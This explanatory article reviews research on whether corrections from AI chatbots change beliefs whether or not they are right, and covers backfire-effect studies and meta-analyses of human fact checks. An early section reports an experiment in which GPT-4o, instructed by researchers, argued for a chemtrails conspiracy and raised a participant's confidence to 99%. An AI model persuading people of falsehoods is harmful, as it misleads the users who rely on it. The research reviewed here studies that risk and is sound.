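# Do corrections from AI chatbots persuade people whether or not they are right?

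## What it means for belief to follow a correction's accuracy

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. A growing number of people use them to look up the news or check something they have read. Some of the answers are corrections, which tell people that a claim they believe or have just seen is false. Since about 2023, researchers have been running experiments on how these corrections affect belief. The corrections often change people's beliefs, sometimes by a lot, but researchers disagree about why, and in particular about whether beliefs would have changed just as much if the chatbot had been wrong.

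*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an American participant who put the chance that the government spreads "chemtrails" in the sky to control people's behaviour at 49%. The researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for the theory, and after that conversation the participant was 99% confident it was true. In a second conversation, GPT-4o accurately corrected the false claims from the first, explaining for instance that the trails are ordinary condensation from aircraft, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

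Some chatbots gave false corrections in January 2026, after the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. When the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture hours later, ChatGPT's answer included the words "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a rival chatbot, suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that ChatGPT got the same question right two days after the raid by searching the web. Whether a user received the news or a confident denial of it seems to have depended on whether the chatbot searched the web.

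Wired's staff knew enough to reject the denial, but other people have had less information to judge by. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, misidentified a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as a picture of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that users began repeating this claim and called for the authentic picture to be flagged as misinformation.

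### The four cases

An AI's verdict is its judgement that a claim is true, false or uncertain, with or without an explanation. Leaving "uncertain" aside, a claim can be true or false and the verdict can be "true" or "false", which makes four combinations. A verdict of "false" is a correction and a verdict of "true" is a confirmation, and either can be wrong. *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, documents both kinds of mistake about the same fire. Grok confirmed a caption that placed footage of the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. When another user asked whether a photo of the scene was real, Grok repeatedly said that it was AI-generated. In a longer trial by Full Fact, most of the models tested said that an AI-generated picture of an aircraft's cabin window was real.

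| | AI says "false" | AI says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is false** | Right correction: GPT-4o rebuts the chemtrails theory. Belief ought to fall. | Wrong confirmation: Grok endorses the Tel Aviv caption. Belief ought not to rise. |
| **Claim is true** | Wrong correction: ChatGPT denies Maduro's capture. Belief ought to hold. | Right confirmation: ChatGPT reports the capture two days later. Belief ought to rise. |

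Some of the best-known research fills in only the top left cell. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. In their first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than in a control group that chatted about something neutral. The researchers always instructed the model to argue against the theory. That suited their question, whether conspiracy believers can change their minds, but it can't show whether the same people would have resisted a bad correction.

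Consider two hypothetical participants, Ana and Ben. Ana checks the AI's arguments against what she already knows and is persuaded only by good ones, while Ben accepts whatever a chatbot tells him. A right correction lowers each one's belief in the disputed claim by 12 points, so their results look the same. A wrong correction might lower Ana's belief by 2 points and Ben's by 12 again. Adding more participants to the first experiment would not help distinguish them, because it included no wrong corrections.

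A third participant, Carla, reacts to any talk of misinformation by trusting everything a little less. If the researchers ask her only about false claims, the correction appears to have worked on her too. People like Carla may be fairly common. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checking, media-literacy training and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false information but also lowered the credibility of factual information. Human fact-checkers leave much the same gap in the table because they seldom publish confirmations. Verdicts of "true" or "mostly true" make up 11% of the articles at PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes, two American fact-checking sites.

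Researchers can deliberately include the missing cases. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, used eight claims chosen to balance true against false verdicts and correct against incorrect AI predictions. In the chemtrails study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a participant's conspiracy theory.

### Discernment, truth advantage and effect size

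Discernment is the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used it in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* to measure how ChatGPT's fact checks affected readers of political headlines. If someone sees 20 true headlines and 20 false ones, and believes 14 of the true (70%) and 6 of the false (30%), their discernment is 40 points. The measure's main advantage is that people can't inflate their score by rating every claim as accurate, as *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) points out. Someone who believes all 40 headlines scores zero. Discernment also doesn't rise when a reader becomes equally suspicious of true and false headlines. If a warning leads the reader in the example to believe only 10 of the true headlines and 2 of the false,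 their discernment is still 40 points (50 minus 10), though a researcher who counted only the false headlines would report a fall from six to two.

People can show high discernment after AI advice even if they are completely unable to tell good advice from bad. If the same reader copies the verdicts of an AI that is right about 90% of true headlines and 90% of false ones, they will believe 18 of the true headlines and 2 of the false. Their discernment will have doubled to 80 points, although they judged none of the headlines themselves.

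Truth advantage comes closer to that ability. It is how much further the same persuader moves people when arguing for a true position than for a false one. If an AI moves people 15 points when arguing for the truth and 9 points when arguing for a falsehood, the truth advantage is 6 points. The persuader has to be the same, since a difference in skill could otherwise affect the result, and the audiences have to be comparable. Committed believers in a conspiracy theory differ from committed sceptics in many ways besides the belief, which is why Costello and colleagues asked participants in the chemtrails study for a theory they were uncertain about.

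A standardized effect size, written *d* or *g*, is a difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. The two differ by a small correction for sample size. A drop of 12 points is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 24 points, and 1.0 if it is 12.

Effect sizes are hard to compare across studies and questions because they depend on how spread out people's answers are. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had an AI talk to people who suspected a plot behind the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. Relative to a control group, belief fell by about 7 points both on a theory participants had described in their own words and on a general question about a cover-up. The effect sizes were 0.38 and 0.27, respectively,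 because answers to the cover-up question were more spread out. How participants are selected can also affect the spread. A fall of 12.3 points in the second of the 2024 conspiracy experiments gave an effect size of 0.79, while a fall of 12.1 points in the 2026 chemtrails study gave 1.06, most likely because participants in the 2026 study had all chosen a theory they felt unsure about and so started with similar scores. Points on the 100-point scale are safer to compare where studies report them.

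### Three questions that people run together

"Do AI corrections work?" can mean at least three things: whether people can tell right corrections from wrong ones, whether the average correction leaves beliefs more accurate than before, and whether the change in belief lasts. Any combination of answers is possible.

How long a correction's effect lasts is a separate question from whether belief follows the correction's accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, the drop in conspiracy belief had not faded significantly after two months. That is good when the correction is right, but it would be harmful if wrong corrections last as long. A lasting change in belief also differs from a lasting improvement in people's ability to judge claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) makes this distinction in its title, and *Chatbot Engagement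 Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* measures it by testing people later on claims that the chatbot never discussed.

The average effect needs a little algebra. Let *p* be the share of corrections that are right. A right correction moves belief *A* points towards the truth, and a wrong one moves it *W* points away. Then

average gain = *pA* − (1 − *p*)*W*

People who cannot tell right corrections from wrong ones can still benefit considerably if the AI is usually right. Suppose *A* and *W* are both 12 points, about the size of the effects in the conspiracy experiments. If 90% of corrections are right, the average gain is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 points. If half are right, the average gain is zero, and if fewer than half are right, the corrections do net harm.

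In terms of this formula, the truth advantage is *A* − *W*, since a right correction supports the truth and a wrong one opposes it. Suppose people get better at resisting wrong corrections, so that *W* falls from 12 to 6 while *A* stays the same. If 90% of corrections are right, the average gain rises only slightly, from 9.6 to 10.2 points. If half are right, it rises from zero to 3. The ability to spot wrong corrections therefore matters most when many corrections are wrong.

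One trap remains, and it concerns *p*. The share of corrections that are right is a different number from the AI's accuracy, because it also depends on what people bring to the AI. Imagine an AI that judges 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly, and users who ask about 1,000 claims of which 900 are true. The AI calls 90 of the 100 false claims false, and it also calls 90 of the 900 true claims false. Half of its corrections are wrong, and by the formula the average gain from them is zero. The same AI faced with 500 true and 500 false claims would issue 450 right corrections and 50 wrong ones, for the full 9.6 points. An experiment on conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, sits at the favourable end of this range. A person checking ordinary news stories from decent outlets may sit near the other end. (Real error rates are a separate matter, and they vary a good deal.)

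### When following an AI is reasonable

It is tempting to treat anyone whom a wrong correction persuades as gullible. That is too quick. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a claim and has no way to check it. An AI that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, tells them it is false. Out of 100 claims that this person holds with 70% confidence, and assuming their confidence is well judged, 70 are true and 30 are false. The AI will call 7 of the true ones false, and 27 of the false ones. So among the 34 claims that draw the verdict "false", 7 are true, and the person's confidence should fall to 7/34, or about 21%. In symbols, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

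(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

That is a drop of 49 points, larger than the average shift in any of the experiments above. It is the correct response even on the 7 occasions when the AI is wrong, because the person cannot know which occasions those are. Their *A* and *W* are equal, so they show no truth advantage, yet they still gain about 29 points on average from these corrections.

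How far confidence should fall depends on how accurate the AI is and how sure the person already was. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, confidence should fall from 70% to about 61%. Someone who is already 99% sure, perhaps because they have just watched the news conference, should end up at about 92% after a "false" from the AI that is right 90% of the time. It would be unreasonable to follow the AI without any idea of how often it is right, or to keep following it after good evidence that it is unreliable on the subject. An AI with an excellent record on old conspiracy theories may have a poor one on this morning's news, as the Maduro case suggests.

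### Three views

One view is that corrections mostly fail, or even backfire and strengthen the belief they target. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) attribute the assumption that brief counterevidence cannot durably shift conspiracy beliefs to the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, among others. Costello and colleagues hold that good evidence moves people, and that AI is persuasive because it can supply relevant counterevidence on almost any topic. A third view is that people follow the AI even when it is wrong. Recent support for this view includes *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which participants who got no feedback on their answers found a model that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

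Sceptics about correction expect *A* to be near zero or negative, while those who think people follow the AI whether or not it is right expect *A* and *W* to be large and about equal. The evidence view is compatible with more than one result. If people can recognise good evidence, *W* should be well below *A*. But an AI can also invent evidence, and someone who responds sensibly to evidence they cannot check will respond to invented evidence too. Finding *A* equal to *W* would therefore not show whether people had trusted the AI itself or the evidence it gave.

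## The view that corrections fail or backfire, and why it lost support

Doubts that corrections work are older than chatbots, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from corrections that people wrote. The milder view is that corrections don't change what people believe. The stronger view predicts a backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the corrected claim more than they would have without it. If either view were generally true, wrong corrections from chatbots would be fairly harmless, because people would ignore them or believe the truth more firmly.

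### Why people might resist

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence more harshly when one dislikes what it shows. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, describe how it could make a correction backfire. A reader who meets an unwelcome fact looks for reasons to reject it, and in doing so recalls arguments for the original belief, including some they had not thought about for a while. Someone who argues back hard enough may end up with more reasons for the belief than they had before the correction, and so report believing it more strongly.

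People may also hold on to a belief because it is tied to their identity. Among the theories that allow for such reactions, Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, include the legal scholar Dan Kahan's argument that denying a scientific consensus can be "expressively rational" because it reinforces a person's membership of a group. They also describe the experiment that inspired much of this research. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. On average, both sides reported that their views had become more extreme.

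Nyhan and Reifler expected people to stop resisting a correction when the contrary evidence was clear or plentiful enough, or when the press and the public had already rejected the claim. They were concerned with ordinary news stories, in which a correction appears next to a politician's quote and readers must decide between them. Even on their account, a chatbot that answers a person's objections at length might succeed.

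### The experiments behind the backfire effect

In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler recruited 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock Associated Press story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq, citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. A randomly chosen group read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, the official investigation that found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the invasion and had managed to hide or destroy them.

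The correction made no difference overall, but its effect depended on the students' politics, as Nyhan and Reifler had predicted. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

In spring 2006 they ran more experiments with 197 students, including a second test on Iraq with a simpler article and a simpler question.

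| Claim the article corrected | Group likely to resist | Effect on that group's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Rose: 32% agreed without the correction, 64% with it |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2006) | Conservatives | Fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue (2006) | Conservatives | Rose: 36% agreed without the correction, 67% with it |
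| Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No significant change |

A further experiment, on a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, produced nothing significant, and the paper mentions it only in a footnote.

Nyhan and Reifler thought that distrust of the Associated Press was not enough to explain the conservatives' response, because readers who merely distrust a source should ignore it, and these readers' beliefs had moved away from the correction. In 2006 they also randomly attributed the articles to the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the attribution made no detectable difference.

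Nyhan and Reifler had more trouble explaining why the Iraq result reversed within a year. Conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, followed the Bush administration in finding other reasons for it, or had less room to argue with the simpler wording. When the researchers looked separately at students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, the correction again failed among the eight conservatives in that group. They wrote that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

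The famous 2005 result also rests on few people. The published percentages are possible only if either 11 or 14 of the 33 conservatives read the correction. Either way, the gap between 32% and 64% comes to about four students. Sainani and Nuzzo, two statisticians who host the podcast *Normal Curves*, discuss a reanalysis of the raw data, which Nyhan had put on his website. In that reanalysis, much of the effect came from students who chose the label "conservative". Their average belief was 2.8 on the five-point scale without the correction and 4.2 with it, but each average came from only five students. The statistical model also predicted a rise of more than a point among "very conservative" students, but none of the four who took part saw the correction, so the prediction came from extending a straight line past the data.

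### Worldview and familiarity

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) distinguishes two backfire effects. In a worldview backfire effect, the kind Nyhan and Reifler were looking for, a correction threatens something people care about and they argue back. It should appear only among people with a stake in the claim. A familiarity backfire effect would come from memory and could happen to anyone. The correction "apricot seeds do not cure cancer" repeats the link between apricot seeds and curing cancer, and people tend to judge familiar statements as more likely to be true. Weeks later, a reader might remember the link and forget the "not".

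Psychologists have good evidence that repetition makes people believe a statement when nobody corrects it, an effect called illusory truth. The evidence that repetition can outweigh a correction was always weaker. For years, researchers cited an unpublished 2007 experiment by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, in which a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine supposedly made readers less willing to get the vaccine than people who had read nothing. Sainani and Nuzzo describe a draft of the study that Sainani recovered from an internet archive. In it, the flyer's readers rated their likelihood of getting the vaccine at 3.2 out of 9, compared with 3.1 for the control group. The readers also rated the vaccine as less important, at 3 points compared with 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later draft might have contained other results, though it would be strange for them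 to change that much.

A 2017 experiment on myths about the MMR vaccine looked like better evidence until Sainani found problems in its data. Exactly 30 people remained in each of its four groups even though 14 of the original 134 had dropped out, and the control group had been less hesitant about vaccines from the start. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), the psychologist Ullrich Ecker, who had once warned about backfire effects, repeated the experiment with 383 participants. The researchers measured attitudes beforehand and used several questions for each outcome. They also added a version that listed the myths, labelled as myths, without any facts. This version should have been especially likely to produce a familiarity backfire effect, but none appeared.

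Corrections might be more likely to backfire through familiarity when they introduce people to a claim they have never heard. Ecker and colleagues found a small backfire effect of this kind in the first experiment of *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* and designed a second experiment to reproduce it. Across the experiments, people who read the corrections generally did not believe the claims more than people who had never seen them. Autry and Duarte also reported backfire, after corrections that appeared without the original claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* failed to reproduce their result. The replication team suspected that the original corrections had been odd, since readers who see an unprompted denial may reasonably wonder why anyone made it, but did not test this explanation directly.

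### The search for worldview backfire

The political scientists Wood and Porter (2016) ran the largest search for a backfire effect in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. They told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, that partisanship still mattered, as people were especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side. But people across the political spectrum moved at least part of the way towards the facts.

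Nyhan and Reifler reported another apparent backfire in 2015, when they found that correcting a myth about the flu vaccine made people who worried about side effects less willing to get it. This was a looser kind of backfire because it concerned people's intentions rather than their belief in the myth. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the experiment with the same methods and questions and found no sign of it. Two experiments on statements by Donald Trump, in *Processing political misinformation*, also found no backfire, as belief after a correction stayed below where it had started.

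Guess and Coppock tested more generally whether people react against unwelcome evidence. In June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about gun control. They randomly assigned people to see graphs that supported gun control, graphs that counted against it, or no graphs. Feelings about gun control were strong at the time, yet neither supporters nor opponents reacted against the evidence. Attitudes to gun policy hardly differed between the three groups. Two further experiments on other issues also found no backlash, and where attitudes changed, they generally moved in the direction of the evidence.

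An average can hide people who react the other way. If 90 people move 10 points towards the evidence and 10 people move 10 points away from it, the average is 8 points towards. Guess and Coppock say that experiments like theirs can demonstrate backlash but can never rule it out for every individual. They looked for it in the groups where it should, in theory, be common, and didn't find it.

Studies that find no backfire may still find a lot of resistance. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* (2016), Jonas Kaplan, Sarah Gimbel and Sam Harris scanned the brains of committed liberals while challenging their political and non-political beliefs. The political beliefs moved less than the non-political ones, but they still moved towards the counterevidence. Motivated reasoning can explain the smaller movement, because it can weaken the effect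 of counterevidence without reversing it.

A recent study gives some support to the milder sceptical view, that corrections achieve little. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) tested fact checks of posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, including politically charged ones about vaccines and transgender athletes. Shortly before the Games, people in the United States, France and South Africa rated some true and false posts and read a fact check after each rating. About three weeks later, 606 of them rated those posts again, along with some new ones. On a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), the false claims they had seen corrected averaged 3.86 and the new false claims 3.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. The corrections had not backfired, but on average they had little effect after three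 weeks.

The fact checks that confirmed true posts had a much larger effect. People gave those posts an average of 2.20, against 3.40 for true posts they had not seen before. Familiarity may explain part of the difference from the false posts, since repetition would reinforce a confirmation and work against a correction. The corrections also slightly raised people's estimates of how many of their fellow citizens would believe a false claim, from 54 in 100 for a new claim to about 56 for one they had seen corrected.

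### How noise can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspected that unreliable measurement explained why so many researchers reported a backfire effect that others could not find. Researchers often measured belief with a single question, and answers to a single question can be erratic. In the studies the team reviewed, 81% of the reported backfire effects came from single-question measures. Backfire appeared in 37% of the results that used one question, but in only 8% of those that used several.

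Erratic answers cause particular trouble when researchers compare people's beliefs before and after a correction, because of regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually low answer the first time will probably give a more ordinary one the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. If answers have the same average and spread on both occasions, the expected second answer is

average + *r* × (first answer − average)

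where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of answers, a measure of how consistent they are. Suppose the average belief is 5 on a 10-point scale, and consider people who first answer 1. If *r* is 0.4, their expected second answer is 3.4. If *r* is 0.85, it is 1.6. Now suppose that a correction lowers everyone's belief by 1.5 points. With the inconsistent question, these people end up at 1.9, so the correction appears to have backfired. With the consistent one they end up at 0.1. The correction worked equally well both times.

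*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this idea with 388 and 532 Americans. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. One group read a correction after each claim and the other did not, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, about 13% of the people who had read a correction raised their belief in a typical claim by two points or more, compared with 24% of those who had read no correction.

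No claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate of such increases with a correction than without one. Corrections "backfired" more often on claims that the uncorrected group had answered less consistently (the correlations between consistency and backfire were −0.61 and −0.73). How important people thought a claim was did not predict backfire, and people who believed a claim strongly were no more likely to react against its correction. Importance and strength of belief should both have mattered if people were defending their worldviews.

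People may answer even a well-written question inconsistently if they have no settled opinion on it. Few Americans, for example, are likely to have had a settled opinion on one of the claims, that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Less familiar claims tended to have both less consistent answers and more apparent backfire, so with only 21 claims it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity or faulty questions explain the pattern. Neither explanation has much to do with political identity.

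Regression to the mean can't explain the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student about Iraq only once. A chance difference between two very small groups of conservatives is a more likely explanation. The backfire effect may also have been real in 2005 and gone by 2006, but later searches for such effects give little reason to expect one elsewhere.

### Why false beliefs persist anyway

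Nyhan and Reifler accepted the new evidence and, as Sainani and Nuzzo recount, joined Wood and Porter in a further study, which found no worldview backfire. Sainani and Nuzzo also quote Nyhan saying in a radio interview that doubling down on the backfire effect would be "a terrible irony". *The Debunking Handbook*, a guide for journalists and science communicators, treated backfire as a real risk in 2011 but no longer did in its 2020 edition.

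Nyhan set out his revised view in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (*PNAS*, 2021). He argues that later research and media coverage had exaggerated how general the effect was, and that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He attributes the persistence of political misperceptions to the fading effects of corrections and to politicians and the media, who keep supplying people with falsehoods that suit their views. Polls that Nyhan and Reifler had cited in 2010 fit this account reasonably well. The share of Republicans who believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction fell slowly, from 47% in October 2004 to 41% in March 2006, even though the government's own investigators had rejected the claim.

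Misinformation can keep shaping people's reasoning even after they accept a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A juror, for example, might agree that a witness had retracted a statement and still rely on it when deciding who was guilty. This effect limits what corrections can do, but a correction still leaves people closer to the truth than they would have been without one.

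### If people move, they may move the wrong way

The corrections in these experiments were right, so the results are evidence about *A* in the earlier formula, but the experiments did not test *W*, the effect of a wrong correction. If people generally shift their beliefs toward what a correction says, a wrong correction may persuade them too.

Motivated reasoning still leads people to resist some corrections, but it only partly protects them from false ones, because they resist corrections that are unwelcome and a false correction can be welcome. In Wood and Porter's experiments, partisans were pleased to see the other side corrected, and they might have been just as pleased if the correction had been false.

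Guess and Coppock came closest to testing false corrections. They showed participants graphs about gun control, attributed them to an academic article that did not exist, and gave different participants conflicting findings. Participants showed no tendency to react against either version. But the graphs were evidence about a disputed policy, and Guess and Coppock did not use them to tell participants that a particular true belief was false.

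## What meta-analyses of corrections written by people found

Several teams have pooled the results of the many experiments that psychologists and political scientists have run on corrections written by people. One team estimated an average effect of more than one standard deviation, which is very large for persuasion, while another estimated an effect close to zero. The estimates differ in large part because the teams compared different things and the false beliefs came from different sources.

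A meta-analysis puts each study's result on a common scale, usually *d*, and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. A common weight is 1/(*s*² + *τ*²), where *s* is the study's standard error, or how far its result is likely to be off by chance, and *τ*² is the heterogeneity, or how much the true effect varies between studies. Suppose a small study finds an effect of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3, and a large one finds 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. If the true effect is the same in both (*τ*² = 0), the average is 0.27. If true effects vary a lot (say *τ*² = 0.25), the two studies get almost equal weight and the average is 0.50, which is not close to either result.

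Publication bias adds to the problem because small studies with disappointing results are the most likely to go unpublished, and heterogeneity gives extra weight to the small studies that do appear. Analysts look for this bias with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some are missing.

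### Invented stories and existing beliefs

The very large effect comes from *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. The samples came from only 20 experiments in eight research reports, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking Study Suggests Ways to Counter Misinformation and Correct 'Fake News'*. Some experiments used real political claims, such as the claim that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels", but others used reports of robberies, a traffic accident and a warehouse fire. In the best-known version of the warehouse story, participants read that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and then that the closet had been empty. Researchers then ask questions such as why the fire produced so much smoke, and count how often people still mention the paint.

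Misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08 in these studies, and corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33 in the opposite direction. By that comparison, a correction undid a little under half of the misinformation's effect. People who had read both the misinformation and its correction still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 from people who had never read the misinformation, which suggests that about a third of the effect remained. The two estimates differ because they draw on different sets of comparisons.

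Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons to believe the misinformation. More detailed corrections had larger effects, but the misinformation also persisted more in studies that used them. One possible reason is that researchers write more detailed corrections for claims that are harder to correct.

It is fairly easy to give up a belief about a fictional warehouse that one acquired five minutes ago. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy tested how much this matters in *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of 65 studies. They reported effects as correlations, on a scale where 0 means that the correction made no difference. The overall effect was *r* = 0.35, but it was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had constructed and only 0.14 for misinformation from the real world. For groups of equal size, a correlation converts to a standardized difference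 by

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

which gives about 1.09 for constructed misinformation and 0.28 for the real kind. The first figure is close to what Chan, Jones and colleagues found. The second is almost exactly what Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, found when they pooled 30 studies of political fact checks with 20,963 participants. Their average was 0.29.

So the origin of the misinformation could account for most of the gap between the larger estimates, but origin is hard to separate from topic. Walter and Murphy found weaker effects for politics (*r* = 0.15) than for health (*r* = 0.27), but people bring loyalties as well as beliefs to political experiments. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, calls the evidence mixed on whether health misinformation is easier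 to correct than political misinformation.

Walter, Cohen and colleagues found that fact checks had smaller effects when they refuted only part of a claim, concerned a campaign statement, or used a "truth scale", a graphic that rates a claim from true to false. They also concluded that fact checks were better at strengthening people's existing beliefs than at changing them, and that the effects shrank as studies more closely resembled how people see fact checks in real life.

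The newest of these meta-analyses, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, covers 56 samples with 27,996 participants. It found an even smaller average effect of 0.16, according to Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, on the psychology news site PsyPost. But this average includes lessons in general scepticism as well as corrections. Fact checks of specific claims and interventions that offered another explanation of the event were more effective.

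That makes 0.16 a poor benchmark for the chatbot experiments, in which the effect on conspiracy belief reached 0.79. The chatbot argued against the specific theory each participant believed, and the researchers then asked about that theory. Stasielowicz found larger effects when the rebuttal was specific and when the message closely matched the question. The chatbot may still be better than a written fact check, but comparing the two averages can't show by how much.

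### What the corrected group is compared with

Suppose people who have never heard a rumour rate their belief in it at 20 out of 100 on average. People who hear it average 60, and people who hear it and then read a correction average 40. The correction worked, because the corrected group believes the rumour 20 points less than those who heard only the rumour. But the corrected group still believes it 20 points more than those who never heard it, and this remaining difference is called the continued influence effect.

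Researchers can use one experiment to measure both how much a correction reduces the effect of misinformation and how much of that effect remains. In part of *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, 166 people received misinformation alone, misinformation with a correction, or the correction alone. The two groups that received the correction relied on the misinformation less than the group that did not, and they did not differ significantly from each other, so the correction seemed to remove nearly all of the misinformation's effect in this experiment.

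Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small influence on people after it was corrected (*r* = −0.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10). This influence was only just statistically significant. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, when they suited the audience's worldview, and when they came from the source of the misinformation.

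An average of 0.10 is much lower than the 0.75 to 1.06 that Chan, Jones and colleagues found for what should be the same effect. One possible explanation is that some corrections overshoot, which would pull the average towards zero even if others leave a lot of misinformation in place. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes an overshoot of this kind. After researchers corrected flattering misinformation related to COVID-19, people had a lower opinion of its subject than they had at the start. Unflattering misinformation continued to harm people's opinion of its subject after it was corrected. But nobody has shown that overshooting explains the gap between the two meta-analyses.

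### The dispute over science

The most pessimistic result also stems from confusion about comparison groups. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had also worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, published another on misinformation about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk it did not work on average. After they fixed some coding errors, their estimate was 0.11, based on 245 effect sizes from 75 studies, and was not significantly different from zero.

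Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argued in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the null result came from averaging two different effects. Chan and Albarracín had combined the drop in belief after a correction, counted as positive, with the misinformation's remaining influence, counted as negative. For the rumour above, this means averaging +20 and −20, which gives zero even though the correction removed half of the rumour's effect.

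In general, if misinformation raises belief by *m* points and a correction lowers it by *c*, the average of the two measures is

[*c* − (*m* − *c*)] / 2 = *c* − *m*/2

This is zero when the correction undoes exactly half of the damage and negative when it undoes a third, even though belief has fallen.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had failed. When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, corrections had an effect of 0.48 and the remaining influence was 0.39. The combined figure was slightly positive mostly because the data contained more results on the effect of corrections. He advised readers not to cite his separate averages either, because the studies within each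 group still differed greatly.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They explained that by "debunking" they had meant removing a misconception, not just reducing belief in it. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining the effects let them use far more of the data for their main aim, which was to study what makes corrections work better or worse. They wrote that they had never suggested corrections had no effect, and they gave the effect of corrections alone as 0.39.

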